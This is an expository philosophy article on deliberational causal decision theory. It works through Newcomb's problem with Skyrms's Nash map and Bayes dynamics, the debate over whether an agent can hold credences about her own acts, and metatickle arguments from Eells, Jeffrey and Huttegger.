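# Deliberational causal decision theory on Newcomb's problem

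## Setting up Newcomb's problem for a deliberating agent

Deliberational causal decision theory treats deciding as a process. Decision theory is about which of the available acts an agent ought to choose, given how much she values the possible outcomes (her utilities) and how strongly she believes various things about the world (her credences, numbers between 0 and 1). Usually, the agent calculates the expected utility of each act once and chooses the act with the highest. In the deliberational version, she treats the result of this calculation as evidence about what she is going to do. That may in turn be evidence about the world, so she revises her credences and recalculates until nothing changes. Defenders of the deliberational theory use this procedure to answer a complaint about causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge an act by what she can expect it to bring about.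 The complaint is that causal decision theory's advice can change as soon as the agent accepts it.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent who knows the full setup faces a clear box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box and left it empty if he expected her to two-box.

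| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent also needs a view of how accurate the predictor is. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) supposes that her credence that the opaque box contains the million is 0.9 given that she one-boxes and 0.1 given that she two-boxes, and that she values money in proportion to its amount.

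### Two kinds of expected utility

A state, in what follows, is a way the world might be that the agent's act cannot affect. Newcomb's problem has two: the million is in the box, or the box is empty. Write Cr(S) for her credence in a state S, Cr(S | A) for her credence in S conditional on her doing act A, and U(A & S) for the utility of doing A when S holds. Then, summing over the states:

Evidential expected utility of A = Σ Cr(S | A) × U(A & S)

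Causal expected utility of A = Σ Cr(S) × U(A & S)

The formulas differ only in their weights. Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by how likely the agent would consider the state if she learned that she was doing A. Causal decision theorists use her current credence in the state, which is the same for every act because the act does not affect the state.

With Huttegger's numbers the evidential sums are:

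One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An agent who maximises evidential expected utility takes one box, because one-boxing has a much higher evidential expected utility than two-boxing. If the predictor is equally reliable about both acts, his reliability only has to exceed 50.05 percent for one-boxing to come out ahead.

For the causal sums, let p be her unconditional credence that the million is in the box:

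One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected utility of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever p is. Spencer and Wells prove in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that this holds for any credences the agent might have. They also set out the more familiar causal dominance argument, which doesn't use expected utility. The opaque box either contains the million or it doesn't. Either way, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so the agent should take both. This argument doesn't require credences, which matters below.

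### What can count as a state

Dominance reasoning can lead an agent to the wrong choice if the states she uses depend on what she does. Spencer and Wells adapt an example in which an extortionist will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. A new windshield costs $1,000, so she should pay. But suppose she takes "the windshield ends up broken" and "the windshield ends up whole" as her states, even though which one obtains depends on whether she pays. In each state she is $10 better off if she hasn't paid, so by dominance reasoning she would refuse.

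The same mistake can be harder to spot, as in an example from *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007). Harry must bet on either the Yankees or the Red Sox in a baseball game, and he is 90 percent confident that the Yankees will win. A bet on the Yankees wins him $1 or loses him $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins him $2 or loses him $1. If the states are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the Yankees bet has an expected value of 70 cents and the Red Sox bet has an expected value of minus 70 cents. If the states are instead "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is better by a dollar in both, because it pays $2 instead of $1 if he wins and costs him $1 instead of $2 if he loses. If Harry reasons this way, he will always bet on the Red Sox and, if the Yankees do win nine games in ten, lose an average of 70 cents a game.

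Arntzenius attributes the problem to the correlation between Harry's choice of bet and whether he wins. Bets on the Yankees win nine times in ten and bets on the Red Sox only one time in ten, so Harry's overall credence in winning is the wrong weight for either bet. But correlation can't be the whole test, because the contents of the opaque box are also correlated with what people choose. Arntzenius, who asks agents to avoid correlated states only in normal circumstances, still regards those contents as the right states for Newcomb's problem. A causal test distinguishes the two cases. If the Yankees win, Harry's choice of bet determines whether "I win my bet" is true, whereas the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem has no effect on whether the million is in the box.

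Brian Skyrms and David Lewis built this restriction into their versions of causal decision theory in the early 1980s. Skyrms's states fully specify the factors outside the agent's influence, while Lewis's are hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. In Newcomb's problem, the states on either account correspond to the possible contents of the box.

### Advice that undoes itself

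Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at every credence, so its recommendation doesn't change when the agent learns what she has decided. The question of whether it could change comes from another case, Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper retold in the 1978 paper that introduced causal decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees overnight to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, as Death had planned.

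Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes the story with the details that make it a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. The states are "the book names Damascus" and "the book names Aleppo". For illustration, let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the man have credence 0.9 that the book names whichever city he ends up in. Suppose he starts out 60 percent confident that it names Damascus. Aleppo then has a causal expected utility of 0.6 and Damascus 0.4, so he decides on Aleppo. But now he expects to be in Aleppo, so he is 90 percent confident that the book names Aleppo. Going there is then worth 0.1 and staying in Damascus 0.9. If he changes his mind, the two values swap and he has the same reason to change it back.

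This is decision instability, in which settling on any available act gives the agent reason to prefer another. An act is ratifiable if it still has maximal causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Neither city is a ratifiable choice for the man in Damascus. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who has decided on it has credence 0.1 that the million is there, and so values two-boxing at $101,000 and one-boxing at $100,000. One-boxing isn't ratifiable, because an agent who has decided on it values it at $900,000 and two-boxing at $901,000.

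Armendt argues that the man should not ignore the evidence his own decision gives him, because a rational choice should draw on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when she makes it. If the man believes that he is about to leave for Aleppo and that the book is reliable, he has a belief about where Death will be, and leaving it out of his calculation misuses causal decision theory. The agent in Newcomb's problem also faces a reliable prediction of her own act, so her leaning one way or the other is evidence about the money, and she should use it too. Critics of causal decision theory, including Andy Egan, have since built counterexamples modeled on the Damascus case, so its defenders need to explain what happens when an agent takes this evidence into account.

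### Can a deliberating agent have credences about her own acts?

Any such account needs act credences: degrees of belief, held while deliberating, that she will end up doing this or that. Huttegger describes a feedback loop that runs from the agent's act credences to her credences in the states, from there to the expected utilities, and back to her act credences. For Newcomb's problem the first link is:

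Cr(million) = 0.9 × Cr(one-boxing) + 0.1 × Cr(two-boxing)

An agent who thinks herself equally likely to do either is therefore 50 percent confident that the million is there.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that a deliberating agent can have credences about which option she will choose. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz separates a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, an agent cannot give her options probability 0 or 1 while she is choosing among them. On the strong thesis, she cannot give them any probability. Only the strong thesis would prevent the feedback loop from starting.

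The main arguments for the strong thesis concern betting. On a common view, to have credence 0.7 in rain is to regard 70 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. Whether a bet is worth taking then depends on the ratio of price to prize. Spohn observed in 1977 that bets on one's own acts don't work like this. Suppose an agent slightly prefers B to A, and would need an extra 4 units of utility to choose A instead. Rabinowicz has her consider a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15. It nets her 5, so she should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio but nets her only 2, so she should turn it down. The ratio therefore doesn't determine her attitude to the bet, and on the betting view she then has no credence in A.

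Levi goes further and argues that if the agent can choose the bet and the act together, she loses nothing by paying the full prize for a bet on her best act, as long as she also does that act. Her betting rate is therefore 1 for the best act and 0 for every inferior act. But Levi also holds that an act isn't open to her if she is certain not to perform it. It would follow that only her best acts are open to her, so the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

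Rabinowicz finds a gap in each argument. Spohn's agent takes the bet on A only because she is sure that she will then do A, which makes her certain of her own rationality, and even the weak thesis rules that out. Levi infers from her willingness to bet on A *and* do A that she is willing to take the bet considered by itself. But a motorist stuck behind a slow truck may be happy to swerve and accelerate, and still be unwise to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Rabinowicz grants that an agent has no ordinary betting rate for the acts she is choosing among, because the offer of a bet changes how likely she is to do them. He concludes that betting rates are a poor measure of credence in such cases, and that she may still have credences about those acts.

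This seems right, and it doesn't apply only to choices. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably still be awake at 5 a.m., so the bet would change the confidence it was supposed to measure. Against Levi, he adds that an agent can be certain she will choose rationally without yet knowing which act is rational, and that she deliberates to find that out. Levi had already made a partial concession in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). In a passage Hájek quotes, he allows that act credences are incoherent only if we assume that the principles of choice must sometimes have something to exclude.

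Spohn also argued more simply that the agent picks the act she likes best, "be its probability as it may", so act credences play no role in her decision and there is no point in ascribing them to her. Rabinowicz replies that they help explain the instability of cases like Death in Damascus, and Hájek replies that they are central to the theories of Skyrms and Arntzenius. These replies will be less convincing to someone who doubts that those theories are worth having. Hájek's other reply doesn't depend on the theories' value. He argues that an agent who hasn't made up her mind is uncertain what she will do, and credences are how we ordinarily represent uncertainty, whether or not she uses them.

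James Joyce gave Levi a different answer in 2002. As Hájek reports the point, the agent's own volition is evidence about what she will do, and it outweighs whatever an onlooker could learn from her past behaviour. Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, goes further and argues that her beliefs about her immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence strong enough to outweigh any earlier correlation. In this sense she is free to believe what she wants about them. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of the dispute with Levi is about words. Both sides accept that a deliberating agent has something that comes in degrees and is directed at an act. Joyce counts it as a kind of belief, and the tradition that descends from Frank Ramsey counts it as an intention. The label matters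 little for the deliberational procedure, but the procedure does require this quantity to bear on the agent's credence in the million, and someone who calls it an intention could still deny that it does.

Suppose the objection stands after all. Rabinowicz notes, citing Spohn and Levi, that the strong thesis extends from acts to every event whose probability depends on them. If the agent had credence 0.34 in the million, the equation above would imply that her credence in one-boxing was (0.34 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.3. So if she can't have a credence in one-boxing, she can't have one in the million either. The deliberational dynamics would then have no credences to revise, and neither act in Newcomb's problem would have a definite causal expected utility. The man in Damascus would get no guidance, because neither of his options is better in both states.

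The case for two-boxing would survive, because the dominance argument needs only the payoffs and the fact that the choice does not affect what is in the opaque box. Spencer and Wells reject the argument's main premise, that an agent may never choose a causally dominated act. One of the cases supporting their view involves a predictor who tries to frustrate the agent. Two opaque boxes hold $100 between them, and if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take one of them, he put all the money in the other. She can instead take an envelope containing $40. The causal expected utilities of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and the envelope never has the highest expected utility. Spencer and Wells nonetheless think she should take the envelope. They still support two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but on other grounds, and their objection does not concern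 act credences.

### Who built the procedure

Skyrms developed most of the machinery. His 1982 article "Causal Decision Theory" contains his version of the causal formula, an early discussion of how deliberation unfolds, and his own unstable case, about a mean demon, which has the same structure as Death in Damascus. *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (Skyrms 1990) develops the account of deliberation into a general theory of how act credences should change and connects it with the equilibrium concepts of game theory.

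Arntzenius (online 2007, in print 2008) named deliberational causal decision theory and required a rational agent's credences to be in equilibrium when her deliberation ends. He wanted a causal theory whose followers could not foresee regretting their decisions, and he describes the last part of his paper, which sets out the procedure, as little more than an exposition of Skyrms. Joyce's 2012 paper "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" reaches nearly the same conclusion from a premise about evidence. As Armendt describes the argument, an agent must take into account all freely available relevant information before she acts, and in an unstable problem her own deliberation keeps producing more of it until she reaches equilibrium.

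## Running causal deliberation on Newcomb's problem, step by step

In Skyrms's model, an agent who hasn't made up her mind moves towards a decision a little at a time by repeating the same steps:

1. She starts with a credence in each act.
2. She works out each act's causal expected utility from her current credences in the states.
3. She averages those utilities, weighting each by her credence in the act. The result is the status quo.
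4. She revises her act credences in favour of acts that beat the status quo.
5. She adjusts her credences in the states to fit, and goes back to step 2.

When a whole round changes nothing, she has reached a deliberational equilibrium.

Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a set of lectures that outlines Skyrms's 1990 book, interprets the status quo as the expected utility the agent would have if she had to stop deliberating now and did each act with the probability she currently gives it. She doesn't go straight to the act with the highest expected utility because further deliberation may produce information that changes the expected utilities. As long as she thinks this could change her decision, she has a reason to continue.

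In step 4 she must use a rule that seeks the good. This means that she raises an act's credence only if the act beats the status quo, and that she raises the total credence of all the acts that do. For step 5, Arntzenius thinks it most natural to hold fixed her credences in the states conditional on her acts, although he doesn't make this part of the theory's definition. In Newcomb's problem those conditional credences are 0.9 and 0.1. If q is her credence in one-boxing, the quantities she needs are:

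Credence in the million = 0.1 + 0.8q

Causal expected utility of one-boxing = $100,000 + $800,000q

Causal expected utility of two-boxing = $101,000 + $800,000q

Status quo = $101,000 + $799,000q

The last line is the average of the two before it, with weights q and 1 − q. Two-boxing is worth 1,000q dollars more than the status quo, and one-boxing is worth 1,000(1 − q) dollars less. At even odds, for example, one-boxing is worth $500,000, two-boxing $501,000 and the status quo $500,500.

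### The Nash map

A rule that seeks the good has to move this agent towards two-boxing, but it could do so quickly or slowly. Skyrms worked mainly with two rules. One of them, the Nash map, comes from a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. It uses an act's covetability, which is the amount by which the act beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The new credence in an act A is:

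New Cr(A) = (k × Cr(A) + covetability of A) ÷ (k + total covetability of all acts)

The constant k is the index of caution. The higher it is, the more slowly the agent moves towards acts that look better than the status quo.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a covetability of zero and two-boxing has a covetability of 1,000q, so the new value of q is kq ÷ (k + 1,000q). The change is easier to follow using the reciprocal, 1/q, which grows by 1,000/k in each round. If k is 1,000, the reciprocal grows by 1 each round, so an agent who starts at even odds has a credence in one-boxing of 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on.

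| Round | Credence in one-boxing | Credence in the million | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.500 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.367 | $366,667 | $367,667 | $367,333 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.300 | $300,000 | $301,000 | $300,750 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.260 | $260,000 | $261,000 | $260,800 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.180 | $180,000 | $181,000 | $180,900 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 | $108,990 |
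| 998 | 1/1,000 | 0.101 | $100,800 | $101,800 | $101,799 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.100 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $101,000 |

The speed depends heavily on k. Because k is added to amounts of utility, its effect depends on the units. If utility is in dollars and k is 1, the first round takes q from 1/2 to 1/1,002. If k is a million, 1/q grows by only 0.001 in each round.

Whatever k is, q approaches zero without reaching it, so an agent who follows the map needs a stopping rule. In *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, Pacuit simulates a two-player game and ends deliberation once the covetabilities fall below 0.01. An agent in Newcomb's problem who stops when two-boxing beats the status quo by less than a dollar stops at round 999, with credence 1/1,001 in one-boxing.

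### Bayes dynamics

The other rule, Bayes dynamics, multiplies each credence by the ratio of the act's expected utility to the status quo:

New Cr(A) = Cr(A) × expected utility of A ÷ status quo

The name comes from Bayes' theorem. When an agent learns some evidence, she multiplies her credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, then rescales her credences so that they add up to 1. As Pacuit explains, a deliberating agent has no such evidence, only the result of her latest calculation. The rule uses expected utility in place of the missing probability. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, calls the rule the Darwin dynamic and traces it to the evolutionary games that John Maynard Smith studied.

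Credences can't be negative, so the utilities can't be either, and this is usually ensured by setting the lowest utility to zero. The worst outcome in Newcomb's problem is getting $0, so the dollar amounts can be used as utilities without adjustment.

Starting from even odds, the first round takes q from 0.5 to 0.5 × 500,000 ÷ 500,500, or about 0.4995. Each round multiplies the odds on two-boxing by the ratio of the two expected utilities, 1 + 1/(100 + 800q), which raises them by 0.2 percent at even odds and by almost 1 percent when q is near zero. The agent needs about a thousand rounds to get from even odds to 99 to 1, compared with 98 under the Nash map with k = 1,000. Bayes dynamics is faster later on, because it shrinks q by a roughly constant proportion each round, while the Nash map shrinks it by a smaller and smaller proportion. Getting q down to one in a million takes fewer than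 2,000 rounds of Bayes dynamics and almost a million of the Nash map.

These speeds should not matter much. Adding a million dollars to every outcome would leave the decision problem unchanged, but it would slow down Bayes dynamics by bringing the two expected utilities closer in proportion. The Nash map would run exactly as before, because it depends only on differences in utility.

### Why the end point doesn't depend on the rule

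As long as q is above zero, two-boxing beats the status quo by 1,000q dollars and one-boxing doesn't beat it. An agent whose rule seeks the good must therefore raise her credence in two-boxing, so q falls in every round. Since q keeps falling but never drops below zero, it approaches some limit L.

Now suppose the rule is continuous, so that a small change in the agent's credences at the start of a round makes only a small change in her credences at the end. As q approaches L, the next value of q also approaches L, because the sequence converges. By continuity, the next value also approaches the value the rule would produce from L itself. These two limits must be equal, so the rule leaves L unchanged. But the rule lowers every q above zero, so L must be zero, and the agent converges on two-boxing.

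Without continuity, a rule that seeks the good may not lead to equilibrium. For example, an agent might halve the distance between q and 1/4 whenever q is above 1/4, and halve q itself when it is 1/4 or less. Her rule seeks the good, but if she starts at 1/2 she will approach 1/4 forever without getting below it, because the rule jumps at 1/4. Arntzenius calls continuity a very mild demand, and uses it with Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that any problem with finitely many acts and states has at least one equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent who starts elsewhere will converge to an equilibrium. In Newcomb's problem, an agent whose rule is continuous and seeks the good does converge, because she always moves in the same direction.

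The argument also assumes that she uses the same rule throughout. Armendt mentions rules whose adjustments shrink over time, which can help in problems where the agent would otherwise swing back and forth. Here, such a rule could keep q from approaching 0. If the index of caution started at 1,000 and doubled each round, 1/q would grow by 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, so q would never fall below 1/4.

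The gap between the two expected utilities doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. The conditional credences 0.9 and 0.1 affect both utilities equally, so the gap is $1,000 whether the predictor is perfect or tosses a coin. Under the Nash map, the path is also the same for every predictor, so only the columns after the second in the table change. The exact payoffs aren't essential either. If the agent valued extra money less the more she had, the gap would vary from round to round, but it would stay positive as long as she preferred two-boxing's outcome in each state.

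The result is more sensitive to how she carries out step 5. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes an alternative in which she holds fixed her credences in the acts conditional on the states. He has in mind an agent who thinks of her choice as partly an effect of the state she is in. If the agent in Newcomb's problem starts at even odds, her credence in one-boxing is 0.9 given that the million is there and 0.1 given that it isn't. Her overall credence in one-boxing is an average of the two, so it can't fall below 0.1. It drops to 0.1, at which point she is certain that the box is empty, and stays there. Two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing and still beats the status quo, now by $100, but her credence in it can't rise above 0.9. Joyce leans towards this way of updating for a case of Egan's in which a brain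 lesion influences the agent's choice, but admits that he has no principled argument against the other way. In Newcomb's problem, both ways rank the acts the same and differ only in how sure of her choice the agent can become.

### An agent who is certain that she will one-box

If the agent begins certain that she will one-box (q = 1), her credence in the million is 0.9, one-boxing and the status quo are both worth $900,000, and two-boxing is worth $901,000. Under Bayes dynamics, her new credence in two-boxing is 0 × 901,000 ÷ 900,000 = 0, so she stays certain that she will one-box even though two-boxing is better by her own calculation. Harper notes the same exception in a game where Bayes dynamics otherwise leads to the sensible equilibrium. Under the Nash map with k = 1,000, she moves to q = 1/2 in one round and then follows the table from its first row.

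She gets stuck on one-boxing only if she is completely certain she will do it. If she is 99.9 percent confident, Bayes dynamics still brings her back to even odds, but this takes about 5,700 rounds.

There is a case for each rule. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argues in connection with another problem that a coherent deliberator can't raise a credence of zero, since a bettor could exploit her. The certain one-boxer thinks a bet that pays $1 if she two-boxes is worthless, so she would give it away. After a round of the Nash map, she thinks it is worth 50 cents and would pay that to get it back, which leaves her 50 cents poorer whatever she does. This argument is less persuasive to anyone who shares the earlier doubts about bets on one's own acts. In favor of the Nash map, it seems wrong for an agent to keep an inferior act merely because she started out certain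 of it.

Pacuit quotes Skyrms's remark that someone who is absolutely sure what he will do doesn't need to deliberate. This suggests a way around the difficulty. Under the weak thesis that Rabinowicz distinguished, an agent can't give an option probability 0 or 1 while she is choosing, so the case can't arise.

But Arntzenius can't simply set it aside. He regards the round-by-round process as a crutch, because an ideally rational agent would never have the wrong credences and so would be in equilibrium all along. Since some problems have several equilibria, he adds that an ideal agent occupies one with the highest utility. Suppose that certainty of one-boxing and certainty of two-boxing were both equilibria in Newcomb's problem. The agent expects $900,000 in the first and $101,000 in the second, so this condition would select one-boxing. These figures are the two acts' evidential expected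 utilities, so a causal decision theorist would in effect choose between equilibria as an evidential decision theorist would.

Arntzenius's definitions rule this out. On his account, an agent must never raise the credence of an act that fails to beat the status quo, and she must also raise the total credence of the acts that do beat it. At q = 1 two-boxing beats the status quo by $1,000, so she has to raise its credence above zero. Bayes dynamics leaves it at zero, so at this one point it doesn't seek the good. The point is therefore not an equilibrium of deliberational causal decision theory, even though Bayes dynamics stays there. Pacuit states that all rules that seek the good have the same fixed points, namely those at which no act beats the status quo. In Newcomb's problem only q = 0 qualifies, so the highest-utility condition makes no difference.

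Without the second requirement, a rule under which the agent never changed her credences would satisfy the definition. Every value of q would then be an equilibrium, and Arntzenius's condition would pick out the one where she is certain that she will one-box.

### Why the status quo falls

The last column of the table may look alarming, because the agent's expected payoff drops from $500,500 towards $101,000 even though she moves towards the better act in every round.

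At the start of the first round, her credence in the million is 0.5. If it stayed there while she lowered q from 1/2 to 1/3, the expected utility of the status quo would rise by $167, because she would be giving more weight to two-boxing, which is worth $1,000 more. But her growing confidence in two-boxing is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so her credence in the million drops to 0.367, which lowers the expected utility of both acts by $133,333. Over the whole deliberation, moving towards two-boxing adds $500 to the expected utility of the status quo, and her falling credence in the million reduces it by $400,000.

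This is bad news about a box whose contents were settled before she began deliberating. It doesn't make her decision unstable, because it lowers the value of both acts by the same amount and two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. Going back wouldn't help her either. If she returned from q = 0 to even odds between the acts while her credence in the million stayed at 0.1, the value of the status quo would fall from $101,000 to $100,500. Her expectations would recover only once she took her renewed interest in one-boxing as evidence that the million was there, and this wouldn't put any money in the box. An agent who deliberated with evidential expected utilities would respond differently to the same figures.

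Arntzenius relies on Bas van Fraassen's principle of Belief Reflection, by which an agent's current credence in a proposition should equal the credence she expects to have in it later. An agent who is at even odds and knows how her deliberation will go expects her credence that the box contains the million to end up at 0.1, so by this principle it should already be 0.1. That fits Arntzenius's view that an ideal agent is in equilibrium from the start. Skyrms reaches a similar conclusion from assumptions about self-knowledge. If an agent knows that she will maximise causal expected utility at the end of deliberation, and knows which act she will choose for each possible result of that deliberation, then she is already certain of choosing a ratifiable act, which in Newcomb's problem is two-boxing. The gradual decline in the table describes a less than ideal agent, who has to work out what she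 will do.

An agent who acted at round 0, when two-boxing is worth $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000, would take both boxes, just as she would after a thousand rounds. Harper complains of needless steps in a related case, a game in which the first round settles what the other player will do. The agent has nothing more to learn about him, but after eight rounds of the Darwin dynamic her credence in her better act has only reached 0.995. Harper concludes that the rule needs a shortcut for such cases. In Newcomb's problem the agent does learn from the later rounds, becoming more confident that the box is empty. But as Huttegger points out, one-boxing is worse whatever she believes about the box, so even Joyce's requirement that she act only on full information wouldn't change her choice. If she skips deliberation, her credence that the million is there is still 0.5 when she chooses and falls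 to 0.1 once she takes her choice into account, whereas if she deliberates, it is already close to 0.1 when she chooses.

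## Checking the result against evidential deliberation

A causal agent who deliberates about Newcomb's problem ends up two-boxing and has no reason to change her mind. This would support two-boxing if one-boxing couldn't pass the same test. To check, she can run the same loop with evidential expected utilities, a procedure Arntzenius calls deliberational evidential decision theory.

One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × Cr(million | one-boxing), and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × Cr(million | two-boxing) plus $1,000. The gap is Cr(million | one-boxing) minus Cr(million | two-boxing). Lewis works out in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the acts tie when the gap is exactly 0.001. The agent moves towards one-boxing when the gap is above 0.001 and towards two-boxing when it is below. Where she ends up therefore depends on how deliberation affects the gap.

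### If the conditional credences stay fixed

Suppose the conditional credences stay at 0.9 and 0.1. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000 in every round, however confident the agent is of either. Under Bayes dynamics, her odds on one-boxing grow about ninefold each round, so three rounds take her from even odds to more than 700 to 1. As before, the exception is an agent who starts out certain that she will two-box.

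The evidential agent's status quo is $101,000 + $799,000q, where q is her credence in one-boxing. The same formula applies to the causal agent, because both have the same overall expectation of what they will get. The evidential agent raises q, so her expected payoff climbs from $500,500 at even odds to $900,000, while the causal agent's falls to $101,000.

One-boxing is as stable for the evidential agent as two-boxing is for the causal agent. If something made her slightly less sure of one-boxing, she would return to it. Arntzenius notes in a footnote that an evidential agent won't regret a decision once she has made it, provided that she learns only what she is going to do and her conditional credences don't change. So stability doesn't favour two-boxing over one-boxing, because each agent's decision is stable by the standard she used to reach it.

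### Eells and Jeffrey on self-knowledge

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, who defended evidential decision theory in the early 1980s, thought a rational agent's conditional credences would not stay fixed. They wanted to show that evidential decision theory also recommends two-boxing if the agent knows herself well enough.

Huttegger introduces the idea with an agent who feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. Nobody has such a tickle, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which became known as a metatickle. The predictor must be relying on something that also influences her choice. If she is rational, that factor can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires,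 so once she knows what these are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) illustrates this with a gene that causes both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Someone who already knows how much she enjoys cigarettes learns nothing more about her genes by smoking one. Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without assuming a common cause. He pointed out that an agent acts on the credences she has at the end of deliberation, and thought that by then she knows nearly as much about the prediction as she could learn from her act.

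Skyrms modelled this proposal in 1982, and according to Harper, the resulting comparison between evidential and causal agents led to Skyrms's whole study of deliberation. In the model, the gap shrinks continuously to zero as the agent approaches certainty about either act. For example, if p is her credence in two-boxing, the gap could be 3.2p(1 − p), which is 0.8 when p = 0.5.

| Credence in two-boxing (p) | Gap | Act with the higher evidential expected utility | Change in p |
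|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | Two-boxing, by $680 | Rises |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | Tie | None |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | One-boxing, by $799,000 | Falls |
| 0.999 | 0.0032 | One-boxing, by about $2,200 | Falls |
| 0.9997 | 0.001 | Tie | None |
| 0.9999 | 0.0003 | Two-boxing, by $680 | Rises |

If the agent adjusts her credences smoothly, she has two stable end points. One is certainty of two-boxing, which she reaches only if she starts out more than about 99.97 percent confident of it. From almost anywhere else she ends up at the lower tie, where her credence in two-boxing is about 1 in 3,200. Skyrms describes her as nearly sure of one-boxing but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Since the acts tie there, Huttegger takes both to be arguably permissible, so the two theories still conflict, because causal decision theory forbids one-boxing.

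Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act, which keeps her from staying undecided. Huttegger objects that an agent's haste isn't part of her preferences among outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. He also doubts that urgency would push her towards two-boxing rather than one-boxing.

### Closing the gap wherever deliberation leads

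Huttegger traces the problem to Skyrms's assumption that the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. At the lower tie she stops deliberating while her act is still correlated with the prediction, so she hasn't reached the state that Eells and Jeffrey had in mind. Huttegger asks why she should stop deliberating merely because the acts tie, when learning more about herself could still break the tie.

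In his own model, the agent still moves towards whichever act has the higher evidential expected utility. But her two conditional credences also move towards each other throughout deliberation, whatever her act credences are. Once the conditional credences are equal, they stay equal. Each act's evidential expected utility is then the same as its causal expected utility, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

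Her credence in one-boxing may rise at first. Suppose she starts at even odds with a gap of 0.8, the gap halves after every round, and she uses the Nash map with k = 1,000. After ten rounds, her credence in one-boxing is 0.9994. By then the gap has fallen below 0.001, so two-boxing looks better, and three rounds later her credence is down to 0.38. It then keeps falling towards zero.

Huttegger shows that the agent converges on two-boxing from almost every starting point, except when her rule can't move her away from certainty. His assumptions don't determine her final confidence that the million is there. In a simplified version where the two conditional credences always sum to 1, it is 0.5, which he regards as an artefact of the simplification.

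But Huttegger doesn't think deliberation always closes the gap. An agent's deliberation might cycle without her learning anything, or she might believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. In the second case, she thinks that something besides her credences, utilities and decision rule affects what she does, and Huttegger says that she does not regard herself as acting with integrity. She may then one-box. With Newcomb's payoffs, two-boxing wins only when the gap is below 0.001. If the gap levelled off at 0.01, one-boxing would stay $9,000 ahead. So Huttegger's result requires the agent to trust her self-knowledge almost completely, even though the problem is about someone who can predict her.

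Lewis accepted that Newcomb problems can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also guide agents who aren't fully rational. Huttegger quotes this objection and answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that whether people can follow them is a separate question.

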